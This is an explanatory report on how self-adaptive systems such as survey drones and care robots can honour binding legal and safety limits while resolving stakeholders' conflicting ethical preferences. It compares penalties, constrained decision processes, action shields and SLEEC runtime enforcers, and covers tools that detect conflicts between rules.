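# Resolving conflicting ethical preferences among stakeholders in adaptive systems bound by law

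## What is the problem, and what do law and preference each decide?

A self-adaptive system is software, or a machine controlled by software, that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own behaviour while it runs. The classic case is a cloud computing platform that adds and removes capacity as demand rises and falls. Few people care how it does this. But engineers now want the same ability in drones that fly over houses, robots that register hospital patients and sensors that sick people wear. People do care how these machines behave, and they disagree about what the machines ought to do. The law settles some of these disagreements. For example, a drone may not enter restricted airspace, however many people want it to. On many other points, such as how much a survey drone should film near a village, several answers are lawful and reasonable people want different ones. The problem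 is how to choose among the lawful answers when the people affected disagree.

### The control loop

Most self-adaptive systems share a design that goes back to IBM. In 2001 the company warned that software was becoming too complex for even skilled staff to install, tune and maintain. As a remedy, two of its researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described splitting a system into a managed element, which does the ordinary work, and an autonomic manager, which looks after it. The manager repeatedly monitors the managed element and its environment, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes the plan, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. The design is now called the MAPE-K loop, after the initials of the four steps and knowledge. In *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), which restates the design, the knowledge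 consists of models that the managing part keeps up to date while the system runs.

A drone that surveys wildlife, for example, monitors its battery, the wind and its camera images. It analyses whether its present route still meets its goals. If a flock of birds has settled under the route, the drone plans another route and executes it by sending new commands to its motors. The knowledge store holds the map, the goals and a model of how the drone flies.

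All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the goals. Kephart and Chess had in mind an administrator who would set high-level objectives and leave the details to the machine. In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) tested a version of the loop on a network of building-security sensors in Leuven. They assume that the engineer already knows the goals, and they exclude systems whose parts pursue goals of their own. A typical goal in this field is to lose as few data packets as possible, which is easy to measure. Weyns and Iftikhar do let an operator change the goals while the system runs, which they say researchers had neglected. But no step of the loop determines what the goals should be when several people want different things.

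### Who has a stake

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) count as stakeholders the people who interact with a system, the people it represents and the people its behaviour affects. The older vocabulary of value sensitive design, a school of design, has only two groups. A University of Washington *Glossary* distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who feel its effects. Adding the people a system represents is useful because software increasingly represents people who are not operating it.

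A hospital example shows how the roles overlap. Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2024), in *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems*, discuss a robot that registers patients in an emergency department, takes their vital signs and passes the results to a system that ranks them by urgency. They propose giving each patient a piece of software, the Connector, that stores a machine-readable record of the patient's ethical preferences, which other engineers call an ethical profile, and negotiates with the hospital's system on the patient's behalf. The patient is then both a user and a represented person. Clinicians would also have Connectors, which might store their views on overtime or on how managers use productivity figures. The ranking may also change how long someone waits if they queue for a nurse and never use the robot.

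Boltz and colleagues also imagine a patient who volunteers to move down the queue in favour of others. So an ethical preference is a person's view of how the system ought to act, and it need not concern that person's own comfort. Wild animals cannot hold such preferences, so their interests affect the drone's behaviour only if a person or agency represents them.

### Preferences, values and norms

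People use the words "value", "norm" and "preference" loosely, which matters once a machine has to store what they refer to. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network of body sensors that looks for emergencies and adapts when a patient changes what he or she consents to. A value is a general principle that guides what people do and what they think important, and the value at stake here is autonomy. A norm sets the conditions under which an action may or may not go ahead, which is roughly the definition in *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023). "Monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised" is a norm. A patient who switches from full to partial monitoring has shown a preference.

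Engineers can write norms in a form that a computer can check, usually as SLEEC rules, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they cover. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless this exception applies". In the sensor network, one rule requires the system to explain any adaptation within two minutes of making it.

Decision theorists often define preferences by choice: a person prefers *x* to *y* if and only if that person picks *x* over *y* whenever the opportunity arises. Donati, Assadi and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions*. The definition suits a machine because a machine can record choices, but people choose for all sorts of reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences lump values together with other signals, so that an addict's choice counts as an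 authentic preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes the milder view that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a person's values and can stand in for them, but should not be the final target.

Suppose a resident gives a low score to a drone flight past her house. She may dislike the noise or the camera, or she may worry about the nesting birds. Switching off the camera would answer only one of these objections, and a system that stores only the score has no record of her reason. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and neither is necessarily stable or easy to draw out of people.

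### Hard and soft ethics

This literature uses the terms "hard ethics" and "soft ethics" to describe the boundary between what law settles and what it leaves open. The terms come from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who adapted "soft ethics" from "soft law", meaning guidance without binding force, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his work. Engineers now use the terms differently than he does.

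In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) considers a question he hears from policy-makers about why they should bother with ethics when they already obey the law. He compares regulation to the rules of a game. A player who knows only the rules knows which moves are legal but not which ones are good.

Floridi uses "hard ethics" to mean the moral reasoning people do when they make or try to change a law. His examples are the struggle against apartheid legislation and the case for Iceland's law requiring employers to prove that they pay men and women equally. Hard ethics comes before the law and may go against it, so someone can rightly say "I ought to do this" even where the law forbids it. Floridi (2018), in the longer October version of *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after Parks's refusal to obey the law and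 give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

Soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond existing regulation, without breaking, bypassing or trying to change it. Floridi's phrase for this is "ought implies may". He pictures the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid. The base is what is technically feasible, and it widens as technology improves. The sides are legal compliance and human rights. The top is open because the law does not limit how much good an organisation may do.

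The human-rights condition limits where soft ethics applies. Floridi thinks it a mistake to rely on soft ethics in countries that disregard human rights, naming China, North Korea and Russia. In February 2018 he went further and held that soft ethics could rightly operate only within the European Union, since in the United States the regulation itself needed changing. In the less sweeping October version, he allows that a country may respect human rights and still need hard ethics to change a particular law, as Ireland did in its 2018 abortion referendum.

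Engineers have kept Floridi's terms, hard and soft ethics, but divide them differently. Boltz and colleagues base hard ethics on legal frameworks and established social norms, and treat soft ethics as the moral preferences of individuals and groups. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, legislation defines the hard rules and soft ethics defines "personal preferences". Autili and colleagues place law, regulation and safety requirements on the hard side and do not mention social norms there. Hard ethics, which for Floridi was the argument about what the law should be, has therefore become the law itself and no longer covers Rosa Parks's defiance of the law.

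This is probably the right choice for a machine. Few people would want a drone to fly into restricted airspace because it had concluded that the restriction was unjust, and people can still argue for better rules. But calling this approach "ethics" gives moral weight to whatever a legislature has enacted, including in countries where Floridi thought soft ethics should not be used.

The shift in soft ethics from what someone ought to do to what someone prefers causes more trouble. Donati and colleagues quote Floridi's definition, then try to capture individuals' soft ethics with a questionnaire. One question is whether the respondent would enter a private park and steal ripe fruit if the gate were open and nobody was around. If the respondent answers yes and gives respect for the law little weight in the decision, Donati and colleagues infer a disposition to defy the law. That disposition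 is a personal moral preference, but it cannot be soft ethics in Floridi's sense, because soft ethics begins only after compliance with the law. A system that gathers people's preferences will therefore gather some for illegal acts, and it needs a way to rule those acts out regardless of anyone's preferences.

Human rights have also been treated as soft ethics. Silva Junior and colleagues class safety and certification as hard ethics, and autonomy, privacy and fairness as soft values that admit "controlled trade-offs". Yet Floridi's February article names privacy and non-discrimination among the rights that any ethical approach must accept as its starting point. In practice, privacy involves both hard and soft ethics, since data-protection law sets a minimum and people differ over how much more they want. A designer who classes all of privacy as soft ethics makes a right negotiable without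 arguing that it should be.

With that warning, this report adopts the engineers' usage because it is practical. Hard ethics means what law, regulation and safety requirements settle, which no preference may override. Soft ethics means the ethical choices that remain open once a system meets those requirements.

### Ethics as a requirement that changes

Engineers have mostly dealt with ethics before a system goes into service. Some have proposed principles for the profession. *Towards a code of ethics for autonomous and self-adaptive systems* (2020), for example, builds on the code for software engineers written by the engineering societies IEEE and ACM. Others have built fixed rules, a ranking of priorities or a single moral theory into the machine. Autili and colleagues think no fixed setting can work for soft ethics, because people differ, the same person may want different things in different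 places and seasons, and opinions shift over the years a system is in use.

Autili and colleagues argue that engineers should treat ethical preferences as runtime requirements, which the system must meet but gathers, represents and revises while it is running. Designers would specify in advance how the drone finds out what people will accept, how it detects a conflict and how the law limits its decisions, rather than how close it may fly to a house. The paper calls these instructions "ethical meta-requirements" and proposes using them alongside regulation and ethical analysis at the design stage, not as a replacement for either.

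They see three challenges. The first is ethical uncertainty. Designers cannot observe everyone's expectations in advance, and those expectations depend on circumstances. The deeper difficulty is that even a clearly stated requirement may have no single correct reading. To take an invented example, two conservationists could disagree about whether a given flight complies with "Do not disturb wildlife unduly." More data about birds would help only up to a point.

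Values can also conflict with one another. More frequent flights give better environmental data but intrude more on residents and disturb more animals. The same person can want both the data and the privacy. Autili and colleagues add that such values are often incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale for trading one against another, and that a conflict can go unnoticed until a village festival or a breeding season. They want the system to resolve such conflicts within the law and to be able to justify the resolution afterwards.

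The remaining challenge is negotiation among many parties. Programs that negotiate for people already exist, but most of them negotiate over prices and resources, where each side can express an offer as a number. Ethical negotiation would have to handle privacy, fairness and sustainability without reducing them to one score, include people who take no active part, and still finish in time for the machine to act. The procedure matters morally as well as the outcome, because decisions about who takes part and what each side gets to know influence the result.

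Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda with ten questions. They state that the paper "does not propose a concrete solution" and leave experiments, simulations and case studies to future work, so they have tested no system. The case for revising preferences during operation seems strong, since a setting that suits a nature reserve in winter may not suit a village in June. The case for having the machine negotiate needs its own support, because an operator could respond to changing opinions by asking residents again every season or by letting an elected council choose, and a conventional drone could then follow the decision.

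### A drone and four flight plans

Autili and colleagues illustrate their argument with an environmental monitoring drone that adapts its flight paths, sensors and data collection. They treat aviation safety rules and airspace regulations as hard ethics, and the balance between data quality, privacy and ecological impact as soft ethics. In the following invented case, adapted from their example, residents, a conservation agency and the drone's operator each score four possible flight plans from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), according to how they think the drone ought to fly.

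| Flight plan | Residents | Conservation agency | Operator | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 9 | 9 | Lawful |
| X | 4 | 7 | 6 | Lawful |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | Lawful |
| Z | 6 | 9 | 9 | Illegal: crosses restricted airspace |

Plan Z is illegal no matter how anyone scores it. Removing it leaves W, X and Y as the permitted set, the options that break no legal or safety limit. An engineer still has to ensure that the drone stays within this set during flight, and someone still has to pick the decision rule, the procedure that uses the three parties' scores to choose one plan.

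## How can legal and safety limits be made to bind whatever people prefer?

Crossing plan Z off the list is enough when only four plans exist and one is plainly illegal. But a drone in flight makes a new choice every second or so, and wind, birds and other aircraft keep changing what each choice leads to, so engineers have to build the limit into the machine. The four main ways to do this are to take points off illegal options, cap the average number of violations, block individual actions, or run a separate program, called a runtime enforcer, that monitors the machine and changes what it does. These methods differ most when people strongly prefer the illegal option.

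### Putting a price on violations

Suppose the drone uses one simple decision rule, which is to add up the three parties' scores and fly the plan with the highest total. Z, which breaks the law, then wins with 24 points, while the best lawful plan, W, gets 19. To prevent this, an engineer can subtract a penalty from the total of any plan that breaks the law.

| | W | X | Y | Z (illegal) | Winner |
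|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19 | 17 | 15 | 24 | Z |
| Penalty of 4 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 20 | Z |
| Penalty of 6 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 18 | W |
| Penalty of 6, residents count double | 20 | 21 | 20 | 24 | Z |

Z leads by one point with a penalty of 4 and trails by one point with a penalty of 6. If the operator then counts the residents' scores double because they live under the flight path, Z wins again, by 24 points to 21, even though the law and the penalty haven't changed. The engineer therefore cannot tell whether the drone will obey the law without knowing how strongly people feel and how much each person's scores count.

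A bigger penalty would fix this example. Three parties who score from 0 to 10 can never put Z more than 30 points ahead of a lawful plan, so a penalty of 31 is enough until a fourth party joins or somebody's weight goes up. But the penalty can fail when the violation is only a risk. Suppose another plan passes close to the restricted airspace, with a 1% chance that the wind carries the drone in. If the drone multiplies the penalty by that chance, 31 points shrink to 0.31, and the plan wins if people score it even one point higher than the safe ones. An infinite penalty would rule out this plan, but it would also rule out every other plan with any chance of a violation, which may leave none in gusty weather.

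Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about how developers train neural networks. Developers often add a requirement, such as a limit on memory or on unfairness between groups, to the training objective with a fixed coefficient. The coefficient sets an exchange rate between the requirement and performance, but not the level that the network must reach, so the developer guesses a coefficient, trains the network, checks the result and guesses again. In one case the paper reproduces, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and the search for a suitable coefficient took seven training runs.

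Sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the best result that a limit allows. Suppose the aim is to make cos *x* as small as possible, for *x* between 0° and 90°, while keeping sin *x* at or below 0.5. Cosine falls and sine rises as *x* grows, so the best answer is 30°, where the sine reaches the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. For any *c* above 1, it is at 0°, which respects the limit but gives the largest possible cosine. At exactly 1, the two ends tie. No value of *c* produces 30°, because the curve bulges upwards in the middle and its lowest point is always at one end. A drone with this kind of penalty would either cross the airspace boundary or stay much further away than the law requires.

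They recommend stating the required level and using a method that aims for it. They demonstrate one such method, the Lagrangian approach, which still uses a penalty but adjusts it during training, raising it while the network breaks the limit and lowering it when the network is well within the limit. On a task with a target of 70%, this method hit the target across a wide range of settings, while none of the fixed penalty coefficients they tried did. However, a network that meets a limit on its training data may still break it on new data.

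For legal limits, I would put more weight on what Ramirez and colleagues say about accountability than on the effort of tuning. Lowering the drone's penalty from 6 to 4 looks like routine adjustment, but it lets the drone fly Z. Raising a stated limit is a visible change that a regulator can check and dispute. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit soft preferences, which fits the division between hard and soft ethics quite well. An operator can reasonably penalize noise above a village when all the noise levels in question are lawful, but restricted airspace needs something other than a penalty.

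### Capping the expected number of violations

The usual mathematical form for a machine that acts step by step under a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing the moral behaviour of such machines, gives the standard definition. With a single limit, it comes to this:

> Choose the policy π that maximises E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]
>
> subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

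*t* counts the steps of the flight. The state sₜ describes the situation at step *t*, such as the drone's position, its battery level and the wind, and aₜ is the action the drone takes. A policy π specifies what to do in every state. R is the reward for a step, which could represent how much the stakeholders like it. C is the cost, for example 1 when the drone enters restricted airspace and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. Σ sums over the steps, and E takes the average over all the ways the flight might go under that policy. The limit *d* is the highest average cost the designer allows. If there are several limits, each has its own C and *d*.

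Preferences enter only through R, so doubling the residents' scores changes the first line but not the second. The limit stays at *d* however strongly residents prefer Z, which is an improvement on the penalty.

But *d* limits an average. Suppose *d* is 0.01, the drone can enter the restricted zone at most once per flight, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). A policy that breaks the law on one flight in 100 then satisfies the constraint. These violations can be deliberate. The drone could fly W on 99 flights out of 100 and Z on the other, chosen by lottery, which would raise its average score from 19 to 19.05. Maximizing the score under the constraint therefore favors using up the allowance. Discounting weakens the limit further, because with γ at 0.99, an entry 100 steps into the flight counts only about 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

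Setting *d* to zero rules out violations within the model, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if the policy has no chance of a violation. However, the only policy that meets this limit may be to stay on the ground.

*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) tests both strict and tolerant limits on a simulated self-driving car. The planner looks for the policy that does the task best among those that satisfy a "moral principle", which is a pass-or-fail test. The paper defines three such tests, loosely named after ethical theories. The first lists forbidden states and allows no chance of reaching them. The second adds up the expected penalties for neglected duties and accepts any total within a tolerance. The third permits only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same situation.

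They measured how much task performance the car lost by complying, which they call the "price of morality". On the first of three routes, forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit reduced the plan's value by 14.55% compared with the unrestricted plan. When they also forbade normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, the loss rose to 21.13%. Under the duties test, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cut the loss from 16.07% to 7.91%. With the extra tolerance, the car sometimes sped on the first road when there were few pedestrians.

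Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make a car follow two requirements. The car could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, and at most once per trip, on average, it could drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by editing the car's rewards and once by filling in the duties test. Most of the policies from edited rewards either broke the requirements or made the car drive more slowly than necessary. The policies from the duties test always met the requirements, and they took the experts 24 minutes on average to produce, compared with 45 minutes for editing rewards.

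Seven people is a small sample, and the duties test was built to express limits like "at most once on average". Still, these were specialists, and most of their attempts to steer the car through rewards failed. The compliant policies averaged exactly one violation each, so the planner used all that the limit allowed.

A limit on the average suits laws that are themselves about averages, such as a yearly noise budget, and risks that nobody can remove entirely, but it suits flat prohibitions badly. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the same overall plan of finding the policy that best does the job among those that satisfy the norms, but states the norms as logical formulas about obligation and permission instead of numerical costs, which is closer to how people write laws. Some laws are still awkward for any method that evaluates one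 step at a time. A rule against filming the same garden more than twice a month works only if the state includes a count of earlier flights. A rule against deliberate spying depends on somebody's intention, which no sensor can measure.

### Blocking individual actions

An engineer can add a component that checks each action just before the machine takes it, rather than limiting the whole policy. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, this component is called a shield. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes how a shield keeps a learning agent out of unsafe states, and proposes a "moral shield" that removes actions contrary to the agent's obligations. A shielded drone would rank its possible actions by the stakeholders' preferences, the shield would delete any that could lead to a violation, regardless of those preferences, and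 the drone would take the highest-ranked action left.

An example from Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, shows most clearly why a designer might use a shield rather than moral rewards. A robot has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge where people are standing. Now and then someone falls into the water and will drown unless the robot helps. A designer could give the robot a negative reward for pushing people off and a positive reward for rescuing them. But whether the robot would push one person off to reach several others would then depend on how the rewards add up, so the designer wouldn't directly control that choice. With a shield, the designer can remove pushing from the robot's available actions.

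A shield can only remove actions, so it can block bad ones but cannot produce the series of steps needed to rescue someone. Dargasz therefore suggests shielding for prohibitions and separate training for duties. Drone operators face both kinds of rule, since they may have to keep a drone out of some airspace and also make it give way to a rescue helicopter.

An action can also be lawful in itself and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a drone is flying towards restricted airspace at 10 metres per second, needs 20 metres to stop and chooses an action once a second. At 25 metres from the boundary, another second of forward flight leaves it 15 metres away, still in lawful airspace but unable to stop in time. The shield therefore has to forbid flying forward at 25 metres, which requires a model of how the drone brakes.

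If that model is wrong, the protection fails. If a tailwind stretches the stopping distance to 30 metres, the drone is already too close at 25. An error of 10 metres in the satellite position has a similar effect. And if the map leaves out a temporary closure, the drone will fly into it even though the shield works as designed. A shield guarantees that there will be no violation only if the model, the sensors and the stated limits are correct. Svegliato and colleagues make a similar point about their own planner, which can be only as compliant as its models are accurate.

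An engineer can allow for errors by keeping the drone 50 metres from the boundary instead of 20. The operator loses survey data as a result, and someone has to decide how much loss is reasonable, which the law may well not specify.

Svegliato and colleagues call an older type of filter, the ethical governor, "myopic" because it judges only the immediate action. A shield that looks ahead to the braking distance partly solves this problem, but it does not plan a route. A drone that had chosen Z would fly to the boundary and hover there while the shield blocked every attempt to continue. A planner that took the boundary into account from the start would have chosen W. It seems sensible to use both, with a constraint for choosing the route and a shield to handle errors and surprises during the flight.

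### A runtime enforcer

A runtime enforcer can order the machine to do things as well as stop it. The most fully worked-out example for ethical rules is SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The robot's patients have diabetes and follow strict programmes of diet and exercise. Nine SLEEC rules govern how it treats them. In outline, one of the rules for training sessions runs as follows:

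- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case offer encouragement,
- unless the robot has already offered encouragement, in which case ask on the screen what the patient would like to do,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session, tell the patient and alert a nurse.

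A rule can have any number of "unless" clauses and a scope, such as mealtimes, outside which the robot ignores it. An obligation can carry a delay, as in the first line, or a deadline with a fallback action if the robot misses it. For example, the robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently for a meal and must alert a nurse if it fails.

De Sanctis and colleagues explain the order of the clauses by saying that the last one takes priority. That is true only if all the conditions before it are true as well. The exact meaning comes from Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, who translated such rules into ordinary logic. Call the condition in the first line C₀ and those in the "unless" clauses C₁, C₂ and C₃, and number the obligations O₀ to O₃ to match. The rule then means:

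- if C₀ is true and C₁ is false, do O₀;
- if C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, do O₁;
- if C₀, C₁ and C₂ are true and C₃ is false, do O₂;
- if all four are true, do O₃.

The robot checks the conditions in order and stops at the first false one. If a patient finishes every repetition and is then in pain, C₁ is false because she did enough repetitions. The robot therefore never checks whether she is in pain, and after a minute it shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not break off a session when a patient merely lacked motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary programming, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems. Even so, I suspect most nurses who read the rule would expect pain to stop the session, however many repetitions the patient had done.

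The chain works much better in Troquard and colleagues' example. A care robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed. In that case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Distress matters only if the user is undressed, since otherwise the robot opens the curtains anyway. It is therefore an exception to an exception, which is what the "unless" chain expresses. Pain during exercise, by contrast, is an independent reason to stop and would be safer in its own rule.

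### How the enforcer intervenes

De Sanctis and colleagues divide the robot's possible states into three regions. A state is "ethics-respectful" if no rule applies to it. It is "ethics-critical" if at least one rule applies and the robot can still put things right by meeting its obligations. It is "ethics-disregarding" if the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it cannot recover. This can happen because the robot has no rules, because its rules are incomplete, or because it fails to follow them. An ethics-critical state can be routine. For example, a patient who is ready to start training puts the robot in one, since a rule then requires a greeting.

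The definition of "respectful" assumes that the rules are complete, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge. If no rule covers some form of mistreatment, the enforcer has nothing to correct when it happens.

The enforcer itself is a MAPE-K loop wrapped around the robot:

1. The monitor collects sensor readings and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention. A room at 26 °C, for instance, counts as "too warm".
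2. The enforcer proper does the analysis and planning. It runs the rules as an Abstract State Machine, a mathematical description of a program that a computer can execute directly, and this produces a list of obligations.
3. The executor translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot.
4. The robot's own controller puts these tasks ahead of whatever it had planned, once it is in a stable enough state to change course safely.

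The staff can upload new rules while the robot is working. The planner is separate from the enforcer that applies these rules, and engineers can build the planner however they like, including with machine learning. This suits a system that serves people who disagree, because the planner could look for the option that best reflects their preferences while the enforcer overrides it whenever a rule applies.

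The enforcer acts only once a rule's condition is true. It can therefore correct a missed greeting, but a prohibition such as "if the drone is in restricted airspace, leave" would take effect only after the offence. The engineer has to write "if the drone is within 50 metres of restricted airspace, turn back" instead, which raises the same questions about braking distances and sensor errors as a shield does.

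### What the tests established

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 generated cases, each with randomly chosen values for the conditions in the rules. The enforcer produced the expected obligations in all of them. The test robot was a small wheeled one with a cheap onboard computer, linked over Wi-Fi to a workstation that ran the enforcer. The robot received its orders 76.1 milliseconds after the conditions changed on average, and 104 milliseconds at most. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel a little over a metre in the average time.

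They then measured how the delay grows with the number of clauses, counting each default and each "unless" as one. They tested 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules per set and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The rule engine's running time rose with roughly the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so twice as many clauses take about four times as long. This is unlikely to matter soon, because rule sets of about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds. The biggest published rule set they compared has 39 rules for a self-driving car, and a set of about that size took 15 milliseconds.

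De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected answers from the rules themselves, so the perfect score shows that the software carries out the rules correctly. The test could not have revealed a bad rule. If one of the cases was a patient in pain who had finished her repetitions, the expected answer was to show her the next exercise, and the enforcer passed by doing so.

The test also left out the robot's perception. The software fed the conditions directly to the monitor, so nothing had to work out from a camera image whether a patient was in pain or merely tired. De Sanctis and colleagues did demonstrate the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, and it chose the right obligations, but that version did not yet handle time limits. The results are good evidence that an enforcer can follow its instructions quickly and accurately. They don't show how often it would do the right thing on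 a ward, which depends on the sensors and the rules.

To check the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics in computing-related fields who had all published on SLEEC methods. The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, and several of their suggested improvements went into the final set. They disagreed about the rule on patients' data, which requires the robot to share a patient's training or medical data with a person who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised. In either case, the robot must refuse and explain. The researchers had first recorded this exception as protecting the patient's autonomy. One expert objected that it reflected a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy, while two others thought it did preserve autonomy. The final version adopts the first expert's view.

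The robot withholds the data whether the rule is required by law or only protects the patient's autonomy, but the classification matters once somebody wants to change the rule. If it only protects autonomy, a clinic might think itself free to weaken it for patients who seem not to mind, a freedom it doesn't have if the law requires the rule. I think both sides had a point, because consent law makes a person's own choice binding on everybody else. The patient can give or withhold consent, but nobody can skip asking her. Four specialists on these rules could not agree on the classification, so engineers should not expect to sort hard ethics from soft without help from lawyers.

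### Which rules should bind

Only one of the rehabilitation robot's nine rules, the one about data, is labelled "legal". The others are labelled social, ethical, empathetic or cultural, but the enforcer applies all nine equally strictly, so the robot must greet patients in their own language just as it must protect their records. This rule set is too broad as a way to implement hard ethics, because it can override people's preferences on matters where they reasonably differ, though it may be fine as an account of good care.

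There is also the opposite risk, that preferences weaken legal limits. In a shorter companion paper about a firefighting drone, *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) say that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised values and norms, not individual preferences. The paper on the rehabilitation robot is less strict. In it, De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that staff could adapt the rules to individual users, and that a later version might let the robot and the user negotiate over an obligation. That would be welcome for the rule about encouraging a tired patient, but in the rule about consent, a single extra "unless" clause would be enough to let a preference override the law. The simplest safeguard is to keep two sets of rules, one for legal and safety limits that only an authorised person can edit, and another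 that users can adjust within those limits.

Turning every stakeholder's wishes into a limit as well can leave no lawful plan to choose. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that a system might resolve conflicts between stakeholders by satisfying all of their ethical frameworks at once, which works if the frameworks are compatible. In the drone example, suppose the residents insist on a plan that they score at 5 or more, and the operator insists on one that it scores at 6 or more. W and X fail the residents' test and Y fails the operator's, so no lawful plan is left. Hard limits can rule out Z, but people who disagree about W, X and Y need a decision rule that allows some of them to get less than they asked for.

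Legal limits can also rule out every option if two of them conflict. Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" when no policy satisfies its moral principle, and they advise the developer to rethink the design. That advice is reasonable before a drone takes off, but a drone already in the air has to do something before the developer can follow it.

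## What should the system do when the rules conflict or the law is unclear?

Every method of enforcing a legal limit depends on someone being able to write the limit down and the machine being able to obey it. Restricted airspace nearly meets these conditions, because a map shows the boundary and a drone is either inside or outside it. But many rules sometimes contradict each other, have exceptions that nobody has listed, or contain words such as "reasonable" that lawyers argue over. The machine still has to act in these cases, and if its designers have not decided beforehand what it should do, its behavior will depend on accidents of the programming.

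### How two sensible rules can clash

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sorts of contradiction. A "vacuous" conflict arises every time a rule applies. Suppose one rule requires a care robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed patient asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. Whenever a dressed patient asks, the robot must break one of these rules. A "situational" conflict arises only in some of the circumstances where a rule applies, so the rules may work for months before anyone notices the conflict.

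Silva Junior and colleagues give an example of a situational conflict from their body sensors. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver if the patient asks it to stop monitoring vital signs while the assessed risk is high. Another rule blocks the notification if the patient asks for privacy and doesn't agree to involve anyone else. The rules conflict only when a patient at high risk wants the monitoring to stop and also refuses to let the system tell anyone.

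Both rules are justified, since the first protects the patient from harm and the second protects the patient's right to decide. Which one should take priority depends on the law on refusing care and on facts not covered by either rule, such as whether the patient understands the danger. The system could explain the risk and ask again, which would change some patients' minds, but it still needs to know what to do when a patient refuses twice. The people who write the rules have to decide that, and they can't unless they know about the conflict.

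### Finding conflicts before the machine goes into service

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that automatically search SLEEC rules for conflicts. The first, SLEEC-TK, uses model checking. It turns each rule into a mathematical process that tracks time, then explores the sequences of events to check whether the machine could always obey both rules in a pair.

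The second, LEGOS-SLEEC, uses satisfiability checking to analyze all the rules together. It translates them into logical formulas and checks whether any timeline of events makes all the formulas true. To test for a vacuous conflict, it adds the requirement that a given rule must apply at some point. If no timeline fits, the machine can never be in that rule's circumstances without breaking a rule. To test for a situational conflict, it searches for a history in which the machine has broken no rule so far, but a rule now requires an action that other rules block for the entire time allowed.

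Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the robot finds someone who has fallen and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must then call within two minutes, but it must not call for another three.

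They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, because the alarm always gives the robot two minutes and the ban can no longer cover both. But a person who falls and refuses help is then protected from an unwanted call for only one minute, even if there is no fire. An exception that lifted the ban when the smoke alarm sounded would also have passed the software's check, and it would have given much more weight to the person's wishes by leaving the refusal intact in every other case.

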